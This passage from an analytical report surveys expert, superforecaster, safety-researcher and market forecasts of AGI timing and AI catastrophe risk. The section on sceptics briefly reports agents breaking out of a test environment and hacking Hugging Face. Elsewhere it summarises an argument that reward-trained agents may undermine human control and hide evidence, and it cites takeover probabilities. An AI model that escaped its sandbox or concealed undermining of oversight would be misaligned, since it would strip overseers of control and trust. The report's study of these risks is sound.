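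In the first three surveys, which the institute calls waves, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on every forecast that clearly bore on the speed of AI progress, and found no statistically significant difference in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress in most of the others. For example, they predicted that self-driving cars will provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts predicted 20%. The different types of expert barely disagreed. Neither economists nor AI company staff stood out, though people often assume that economists are doubtful about AI and that company staff are excited about it. The subgroups are small enough, however, to hide modest differences.

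### Three scenarios for 2030

Wave 1, in summer 2025, included three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes competent literature reviews and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. In the moderate scenario, it completes almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and companies can hand it projects lasting several days. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, it compresses years of research into months or less, and robots do housework and plumbing anywhere in the world faster than most people.

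Experts on average gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The middle half of experts gave the rapid scenario between 10% and 30%. Members of the public gave it 26% on average, slightly more than the experts, even though they expected less progress on most of the specific questions.

The rapid scenario is only loosely equivalent to AGI, and in one respect it is harder to meet than LEAP's own definition because it includes physical work. Still, the panel gave it an average probability of 23% by the end of 2030, so they did not dismiss very fast progress. This estimate is a useful check on the much later dates from Wave 8.

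### Wave 8 and the date of AGI

The experts' AGI forecast described earlier comes from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. They gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

None of the headline figures is for 2027, but they imply a low probability of AGI by then. If the median expert's 25% were spread evenly from the time of the survey to the end of 2039, about 3% would fall before the end of 2027. Allowing for the 20% chance of no AGI this century reduces that to between 2% and 3%. The chance per year probably rises over time, which would make the 2027 figure lower still. The need for a majority of the panel to agree would also lower it, since people usually take a while to accept that something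 like this has happened.

The gap between LEAP's 2–3% and the AI Impacts survey's 10% by 2027 may partly reflect how each figure was calculated. LEAP's is the median panelist's estimate, while the survey's is an average, which a minority with very early dates can pull up. If one panelist in ten were certain of AGI by 2027, LEAP's median would barely change.

The same wave included questions about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The experts therefore expect about twenty years between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that can do nearly all professional work. Forecasters with early dates for AGI would find that gap very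 hard to believe, because they expect automated programming to speed up all later AI development.

Panelists also forecast what this measure would reach by the end of 2026. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase the panel expected by the end of the year had therefore happened with more than seven months to go. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's near-term expectations were too low, though one benchmark result doesn't refute a median of 2050 for AGI.

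### Who moved

The two groups were further apart on AGI in 2022. In the XPT, about thirty superforecasters and a dozen experts forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median probability that he would do so by 2050 was 20.5% among superforecasters and 45.5% among experts. In LEAP, combining the 80% with the conditional dates gives both groups about a 40% chance of AGI by the middle of the century, though superforecasters reach 40% three years earlier than experts. The superforecasters' figure has therefore roughly doubled since 2022, while the experts' has hardly changed.

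LEAP allows a cleaner comparison than that one, which mixes different people and different definitions of AGI. In both Wave 1 and Wave 8, panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much in nine months, closing more than half of the gap between the two groups.

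Experts and superforecasters came to agree on dates mainly because the superforecasters changed their minds. Months of debate in the XPT had moved them very little. AI improved between 2022 and 2026, and seeing that improvement probably persuaded superforecasters more than the experts' arguments had.

### Wave 9 and the size of the danger

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered risk. The conditional figures for AI catastrophe given earlier come from this wave. The median expert's estimate for 2100 is 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

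Panelists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. Dividing the 2% AI risk in that scenario by this share gives a total of about 7%, which is approximate because the medians come from separate answers. From the slow scenario to the rapid one, the total then rises by about as much as the AI risk does, which suggests that the experts don't expect rapid progress to make the world much safer from war or pandemics.

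Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Their median probability was 70%, against 62% for experts and 35% for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both superforecasters and experts thought that such an event, if it happens, has a 50% chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying each group's median by 50% gives about a 31% chance by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

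Wave 10 covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that, if progress is rapid, life expectancy will rise by ten years and there will be over a million fewer deaths from diseases that people can't yet eradicate. The panel expects both the largest benefits and the greatest danger if progress is rapid.

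### Combining the scenarios

Wave 9's two sets of figures don't give a single probability of AI catastrophe, but Wave 1's scenario shares can be used to estimate one. The overall chance by 2100 is each scenario's share multiplied by the risk in that scenario:

0.28 × 2% + 0.23 × 10% + 0.49 × m

Here m is the risk with moderate progress, which the headline results don't include. If m lies between the other two risks, it is between 2% and 10%, and the total is between 3.8% and 7.8%. The same calculation gives about 2–4% by 2050 and 0.3–0.7% by 2030.

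This calculation is only an illustration. The scenario shares are not quite probabilities, because Wave 1 panelists predicted what percentage of the panel will choose each scenario in 2030, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The shares are also averages while the risks are medians, and averages of risk estimates tend to be much higher than medians. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that the experts who expect rapid progress are the same ones who consider it dangerous, which would raise the average further.

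The shares are also out of date. Experts gave them in the summer of 2025, when it was easier to believe that AI would rarely solve difficult problems in new ways, as the slow scenario describes. By Wave 8 the panel had raised its ratings of AI's impact by 2040, so it would probably give slow progress less weight now. With 10% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 40% for rapid, the range for 2100 becomes about 5–9%. It stays within 2–10% whatever the shares, so anyone who accepts the experts' conditional figures can rule out both a negligible risk and a very high one.

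### Whether the groups agree about risk

Forecasters who agree about when advanced AI will arrive can still disagree about how dangerous it will be. The clearest evidence comes from the institute's project with 22 concerned and sceptical participants, whose estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. Rodriguez and Harris report that the two groups nevertheless gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

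The institute's summary of LEAP's Wave 9 lists only the experts' medians for catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the views of LEAP's two groups have converged on that question. The 62% and 70% for a smaller harm event are weak evidence that they have, because an event with 50 deaths resembles accidents and cyberattacks that have happened many times, and superforecasters are good at working from past frequencies. The XPT groups disagreed most about AI, where the questions concerned events that had never happened, so a question about the death of 10% of humanity is a much better test.

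The experts' own estimates are lower than they were in 2022. The XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 without assuming any particular speed of progress, while LEAP's experts give 10% even if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The drop more likely reflects who took part than a change in experts' views, since it would be surprising if four years of fast progress had made them less worried. The XPT attracted about 30 AI specialists to a tournament about existential risk, whereas LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers who signed up for monthly questions about electricity use, drug sales and self-driving cars.

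## Surveys of safety researchers and public statements by named figures

People who work full-time on the dangers of AI give higher estimates than machine-learning researchers or the LEAP panel. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees how likely humans are to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. When Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

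The comparison is inexact because the Summit question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics. Attendees probably had AI mainly in mind, but one wrote that most of their own probability estimate came from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

### The Summit survey

The organisers published the results for the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Their estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half were between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

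Attendees also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction alone below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that a future without human control might not be bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if considered human preferences still shaped the future after people were gone. Even one person's estimates can differ widely depending on the event. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* summarises the views of an alignment researcher at a major AI company (alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend). This researcher gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity.

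The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, meaning that machines could do those jobs better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopts them. The median attendee gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Of all attendees, 22% gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and 73% gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035.

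This definition includes a lot of physical work, since builders, barbers, restaurant staff and workers in similar trades hold more than a tenth of all jobs in the economy. One attendee would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer-based jobs alone. The median attendee's answers imply a probability of at most about 10% for AGI by the end of 2027. Attendees gave all of these answers before the events that led several forecasters to shorten their timelines in November.

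Attendees' estimates of when AGI will arrive were much closer together than their risk estimates. The middle half of attendees gave a year between 2031 and 2036 as the point by which AGI is 50% likely. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk.

### Objections to the sample

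The results drew several objections when the organisers published them online. One critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, given them memos by central figures to read, then polled them and presented the result as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represent about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

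The organisers accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects people who take it seriously, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. A second critic replied that this missed the point, because the organisers had drawn mostly on one circle and several groups outside it also worry about existential risk. These include campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in the field. An attendee estimated that about half of the groups this critic listed had decent representation.

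The complaint about memos applies more to the part of the survey that asked where the field should spend its money and effort. The memos argued for more work on people using AI to seize power, and attendees ranked that work highly. The memos would have had less effect on attendees' estimates of the probability of extinction, which they had been thinking about for years. The missing groups matter more, but MIRI's staff would have raised the median and many academics would have lowered it.

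A third critic said that leaders in AI safety are selected both for high concern and for expecting AGI early. The critic added that people who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a meeting.

*Experts are highly concerned*, an introductory article on AI risk, cites an older survey with a similar result. Researchers who specialise in alignment and existential risk gave a median probability of 30% for existential disaster from misaligned AI. The two surveys' questions differed so much that the small gap between 30% and 25% doesn't show a trend.

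### The dispute of September 2026

Most people had never heard of these numbers until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views within about a day.

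Coxon gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a figure that made headlines. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). His estimate was about future systems, and Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

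Other employees of AI companies agreed publicly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects posts by nine people. One of them, Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among colleagues. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was frightened by the pace of development but did not know what probability to give literal extinction.

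Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". He said this in one of a set of video testimonials by current and former staff of AI companies, described in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The report gives no deadline for Nanda's figure, so it is a weaker claim than Hubinger's, although both cite 10%.

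Many readers took Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Others questioned Coxon's standing. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could be so certain "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer was apparently counting only Coxon's time at Anthropic, not the earlier years at OpenAI.

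*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to create ways of deliberately slowing AI development. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement gives no probabilities and doesn't mention extinction, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% could have signed it. But it shows that worry about losing control extends well beyond the handful of people who posted in September.

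### Individual estimates compared

| Person | Date | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Human extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda | September 2026 | Human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | Human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | 10 years | About 35% |
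| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | "More like" 10% than 1% |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, gave a probability more than three times Hubinger's, but for a different event. He gave the 35% in the online discussion of the Summit survey and mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what would follow a takeover. Greenblatt thinks a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average over the possible outcomes, and would have about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction, close to Hubinger's figure. The chance of extinction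 within ten years would be somewhat lower, because Greenblatt counts any extinction in the 300 years after a takeover.

Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, gave two sets of figures about ten weeks apart. The first set is in a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), where he says the figures convey roughly how big the problem is and are not based on a model. Christiano first argues that once AI can do all AI research, each improvement will produce more and better automated researchers, which could bring more progress in algorithms within six months than the past nine years or so have. He then argues that because developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, the agents may learn to undermine human control and hide the evidence when doing so earns more reward.

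The second set followed a METR report on the pace of AI research. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from 16 November, Christiano said that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reported this as 10%, which would be two and a half times the September figure of 4%. But his wording was looser, and 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% in proportional terms, so the increase may be smaller than that.

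The near-50% figure in that headline applies only if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, similarly summarises it as the chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. September's 15% over three years was an overall estimate that allowed for companies or governments slowing down. The two figures therefore don't show that Christiano's estimate has tripled, because only the near-50% figure is conditional.

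Christiano also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning systems much better than people at almost everything, within a year if development does not slow. This is the most direct forecast for 2027 from anyone in the table, though it sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. It roughly matches the low end of the AI Futures Project's range of 35–65% for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. On this view, humanity losing control of its future that year is a realistic possibility but unlikely.

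### Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given several probabilities, so a list that shows one number for Hinton has to choose among them. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports a range of 10–20% from August 2026, along with Hinton's warning that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". In September Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate for extinction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier statements that vary more. In one, Hinton said that advice to governments should put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10%. In another, from April 2024, Hinton said the risk was really more than 50%, which is closer to a private opinion than to advice for governments.

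Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, signed the same one-sentence statement as Hinton, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The statement doesn't include a probability, and someone who thought the risk was 1% could still sign it because so many lives are at stake.

*The Problem*, which Yudkowsky helped write, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Because this prediction is conditional, an overall probability of extinction would also have to include the chance that governments stop companies from building superintelligence. *The Problem* argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response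 could avert the catastrophe. In 2025, it did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but said it would be only moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades away.

### The sceptics

LeCun, who now runs the start-up AMI Labs, is the best-known person to put the risk near zero. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports from an interview that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline referred to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blames those incidents on badly designed test environments and says the agents did exactly what people had asked of them. He has also called any estimate of the risk a wild guess, though he judged it much lower than the risk of a nuclear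 holocaust.

At an event in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun gave his reasons for dismissing the idea that AI will rule humanity, as reported by Park (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction"). He said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He also said that it doesn't understand the physical world, and that a new kind of system will be needed for that. Because AI improves gradually, in many fields at different times, he argued, no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate people.

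Hubinger agrees with the first of these points, that current models pose little risk. The disagreement is over whether progress will be gradual. Christiano had also long expected AI to develop gradually, as Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but he now thinks automated research could make progress abrupt. LeCun's exceptions for mathematics and software complicate his argument, because AI research relies most on those skills. If AI can already do original work in them, it might speed up AI research without first understanding the physical world. LeCun could reply that research also needs judgement about which ideas are worth trying, and that showing that a new algorithm works better still requires expensive experiments.

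Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley and the French research institute Inria, rejects the idea of superintelligence altogether. In an interview published on 4 October, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he sums up Hinton's argument as the claim that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, can reproduce this in silicon, and can then make many copies and combine what they learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible and calls the result science fiction. This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on an analogy with the brain, but it does not answer Christiano's argument, which starts from how companies now train their agents and needs no theory of how brains work. Jordan agrees with LeCun that bad engineering caused the summer's hacking incidents.

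The psychologist Steven Pinker also doubts that AI is likely to destroy humanity. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from "AI doom", so a sceptic of this kind can still support work to make AI safer. The essay continues an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, who in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) calls Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

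### Company leaders' dates for AGI

AI company leaders use different milestones, so their dates are hard to compare. Anthropic, which Amodei leads, forecast Nobel-level "powerful AI" for late 2026 or early 2027, and 2026 is almost over. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. That is after 2027, although he is sometimes listed among those who expect AGI imminently.

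In a September statement, Christiano cited OpenAI as saying that within 18 months it might have the capabilities to fully automate AI research, which would be by about March 2028 if counted from his statement. Under most definitions, this milestone comes before AGI. Christiano's own forecast was that it would take anywhere from several months to several years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios in September that the company's models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities", a remark about the present that gives no date for AGI.

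Leaders of AI companies also give estimates of risk. Axios reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 20%. Scribner gives Amodei's estimate as 10–25%, while Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That phrase could cover a permanent dictatorship or a devastating war as well as extinction, so Amodei may think extinction much less likely than 25%. Both men are building the technology anyway, presumably because they think the benefits justify the danger or that someone less careful would build it if they stopped.

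### Incentives to exaggerate and to stay quiet

Critics of the September warnings argue that frightening claims make a product sound powerful, which raises a company's valuation and invites regulation that favors the largest firms. Jordan adds that talk of saving humanity gives a listed company an excuse when it misses financial targets, and that employees who resign in protest gain attention while keeping their stock options. Safety researchers have a similar but smaller incentive, since their funding depends on other people taking the danger seriously.

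The people accused of feigning fear to raise a share price deny it. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote of being willing to give up all of their equity for a 1% better chance of survival. A denial proves little, but other evidence suggests the fear is sincere. Axios reporters spoke to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly frightened in private. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at AI companies and at the British government's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm, which people feigning fear would be unlikely to do.

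Marketing also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell give similar numbers. Many of the machine-learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave 10% or more, and they gained no publicity from their answers. It is also unclear whether the fear helps business. LeCun, who thinks Amodei is "deluded", calls it the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

Other pressures make people understate their concern. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. In testimonials that Reuters described, employees said that AI companies celebrate those who build new models more than those who urge caution. Several who spoke most freely had already left their jobs, including Coxon and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June. Those who stay and speak out risk ridicule, as when *Zeteo* asked whether they bore some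 personal responsibility for the mess. Such risks evidently did not deter Hubinger, Marks and Nanda, who spoke while still employed, but junior staff may feel less secure.

Sceptics have interests too. AMI Labs is pursuing a different kind of AI from the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, so LeCun benefits if people believe those models are limited. Jordan has criticised the language of artificial intelligence in print since 2019 and would find it awkward to change his position. These interests don't make LeCun or Jordan wrong, just as stock options don't make Hubinger wrong.

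Researchers can be sincere and still share a mistake. Jordan describes young employees in Silicon Valley and Berkeley who constantly discuss superintelligence with friends who share their assumptions, which is close to the complaint about the Summit's memos. These shared assumptions would help explain why so many of their estimates fall near 10%. The similar figures from Hubinger, Nanda and Shlegeris are weaker evidence than they would be if each had arrived at them separately, because people in this field read each other's work and know each other's numbers. Someone might also choose 10% as a round number to mean "unlikely, but far too likely to accept".

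### What well-placed people know

Employees of AI companies work with models the public has not seen, and they know how quickly their own research is speeding up. Their statements are therefore good evidence about the near future of AI capabilities and about what people in their position believe. They have less of an advantage in predicting whether a superintelligent system would kill people or how governments would respond, because nobody has observed either.

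An outsider can learn more from researchers' changes of mind than from their estimates. A safety researcher's high estimate is partly explained by the concerns that led them to join the field, but those don't explain why Christiano, who had expected gradual progress for years, stopped expecting it in 2026. It would be just as informative if LeCun became worried.

Collections of named estimates can't show what experts in general think. Journalists look for striking numbers, so Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate Scribner gives as 99.99%, appears beside LeCun in many articles. The lists also leave out people who don't have a number, such as Wolfe and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that uncertainty about how worried to be was precisely the reason for joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical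 work on AI safety. Gowers still thinks the work is worthwhile. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, whether the initial risk was 1% or 50%.

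## Forecasting platforms and financial markets

Unlike a one-time survey, forecasting platforms and markets let people update their estimates within hours of a new AI model's release. They also reward accuracy with points or money. But each question must be about an event that someone can verify, and the events that are easiest to verify are often only loosely related to AGI.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

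On questions about dates, Metaculus users draw a probability curve over the possible dates and can redraw it at any time. The site averages everyone's latest curve, giving more weight to recent ones. It numbers forecasters from the one who updated longest ago (1) to the one who updated most recently, and weights forecaster n in proportion to e^√n.

This formula heavily favours recent forecasts. Of the roughly 1,900 people who have answered the question about general AI, the latest 60 or so have half of the weight, and the latest 190 have about 90% of it. The headline date therefore reflects the views of a small, changing group who probably follow AI news closely. It can also move because different people have visited the site, even if nobody has changed their mind.

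### The tests behind the dates

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. The easier one comes from Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It requires a single system that can:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with some common sense;
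- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, using less than 100 hours' worth of play.

The harder question, about general AI, comes from Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market on a play-money site, copies its rules. The system must:

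- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when it has a suitable robot body and written instructions;
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt.

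Both questions require a system integrated enough to explain its own answers or describe what it is doing, which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. Manifold's copy of the harder question can be settled by a direct demonstration, a credible statement from the developer, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts.

Current AI probably has most of the abilities these tests measure. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February post by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business. Mollick counted three of the four "weakly general" tests as passed, leaving only the Atari game. That count is generous because he credited each pass to a different model (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), and the rules require one system to pass all four. OpenAI's published Winograd scores for GPT-3 were also slightly below 90%.

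Newer models are far better than those three at language and mathematics, so the remaining obstacles may be largely practical. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019. Developers rarely disclose their training data, which makes the limit on SAT exams hard to check. They also have little reason to spend money on a 1980s video game. The question could therefore stay open long after AI has the abilities it was meant to detect.

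*Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) compared the models of early 2025 with each requirement for general AI. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, just short of the average required. GPT-4 scored only 22% on APPS, and Ånestrand guessed that OpenAI's newer o3 would score above 50%. Programming and robotics were then furthest from the standard. AI has since become much better at programming, so the model car is now the requirement most likely to cause delay.

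### How the dates have moved

In 2020 the median forecast put general AI about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. That estimate has since shortened, and most of the change had happened by early 2025. The table gives the median at several dates, with the middle half of the combined forecast in brackets.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | |
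| Early 2025 | | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) |
| September 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 – May 2030) | |
| Late October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) |
| July 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |
| December 2026 | | Apr 2030 |

The Metaculus median forecast for the arrival of general AI was 15 April 2030 in early December 2026, almost the same as the 4 April 2030 it showed in early 2025. In between, forecasters moved it more than three years later and then back. The AI Futures Project's sharp change in November had at most a modest effect on the median, since it moved by only about seven months between July and December.

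Forecasters have been too early about weakly general AI. In December 2024 Metaculus users gave it a 50% chance by 11 December 2026. By September 2025 the median had moved four months later, and in July 2026 it was still more than a year away. One missed median is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since half of all well-calibrated medians should turn out too early. Forecasters may also have moved the date partly because they realised that nobody was running the tests.

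The July figures on Metaculus imply a little over a 50% chance of weakly general AI by the end of 2027. Forecasters there gave a 25% chance of general AI by March 2028, which implies at most about a 21% chance by the end of 2027, and less if the monthly chance rises over time. Even a 15% chance would be several times what the LEAP experts' dates imply, although LEAP's definition, unlike Metaculus's, doesn't require robots.

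### Betting on AGI

Kalshi and Polymarket are the two largest real-money prediction markets. A share pays $1 if a given outcome happens, so a price of 12 cents corresponds to a probability of about 12%. Their best-known AGI markets are about what OpenAI announces. Polymarket's contract pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created AGI, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. In early June, the market put the probability at 12%, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*.

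Kalshi's contract has a similar rule and several deadlines. Around April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed prices of 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The 26% is the closest available figure to a market price for AGI by 2027, but it measures the chance of an announcement by OpenAI. OpenAI could announce AGI under a loose definition to attract investors, or build AGI without calling it that. If Anthropic or Google built AGI first, the contract would pay nothing.

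Few people trade these contracts. By June, 504 traders had exchanged $78,000 on the Polymarket contract. It had about $9,000 of liquidity, so a single buyer could have moved the price noticeably. The Information reported that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million, more than a hundred times as much. An earlier Polymarket contract, on an announcement during 2025, attracted $358,000 and 1,000 traders. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* records late trades in that contract at a tenth of a cent.

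Manifold's copy of Metaculus's general AI question has a much later date than the original. Its 23 traders, who use play money, gave an expected date in 2036. That date is an average rather than a median like Metaculus's, which explains part of the gap. With so few traders, the rest of the gap may mean very little.

### Why markets price catastrophe badly

A trader who bets correctly on human extinction cannot collect the winnings. Shares that pay out on extinction are therefore worthless except for resale, even to someone who thinks it likely, and their price would fall towards zero however great the risk. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most traders alive, but it might destroy the exchange or make their winnings worthless.

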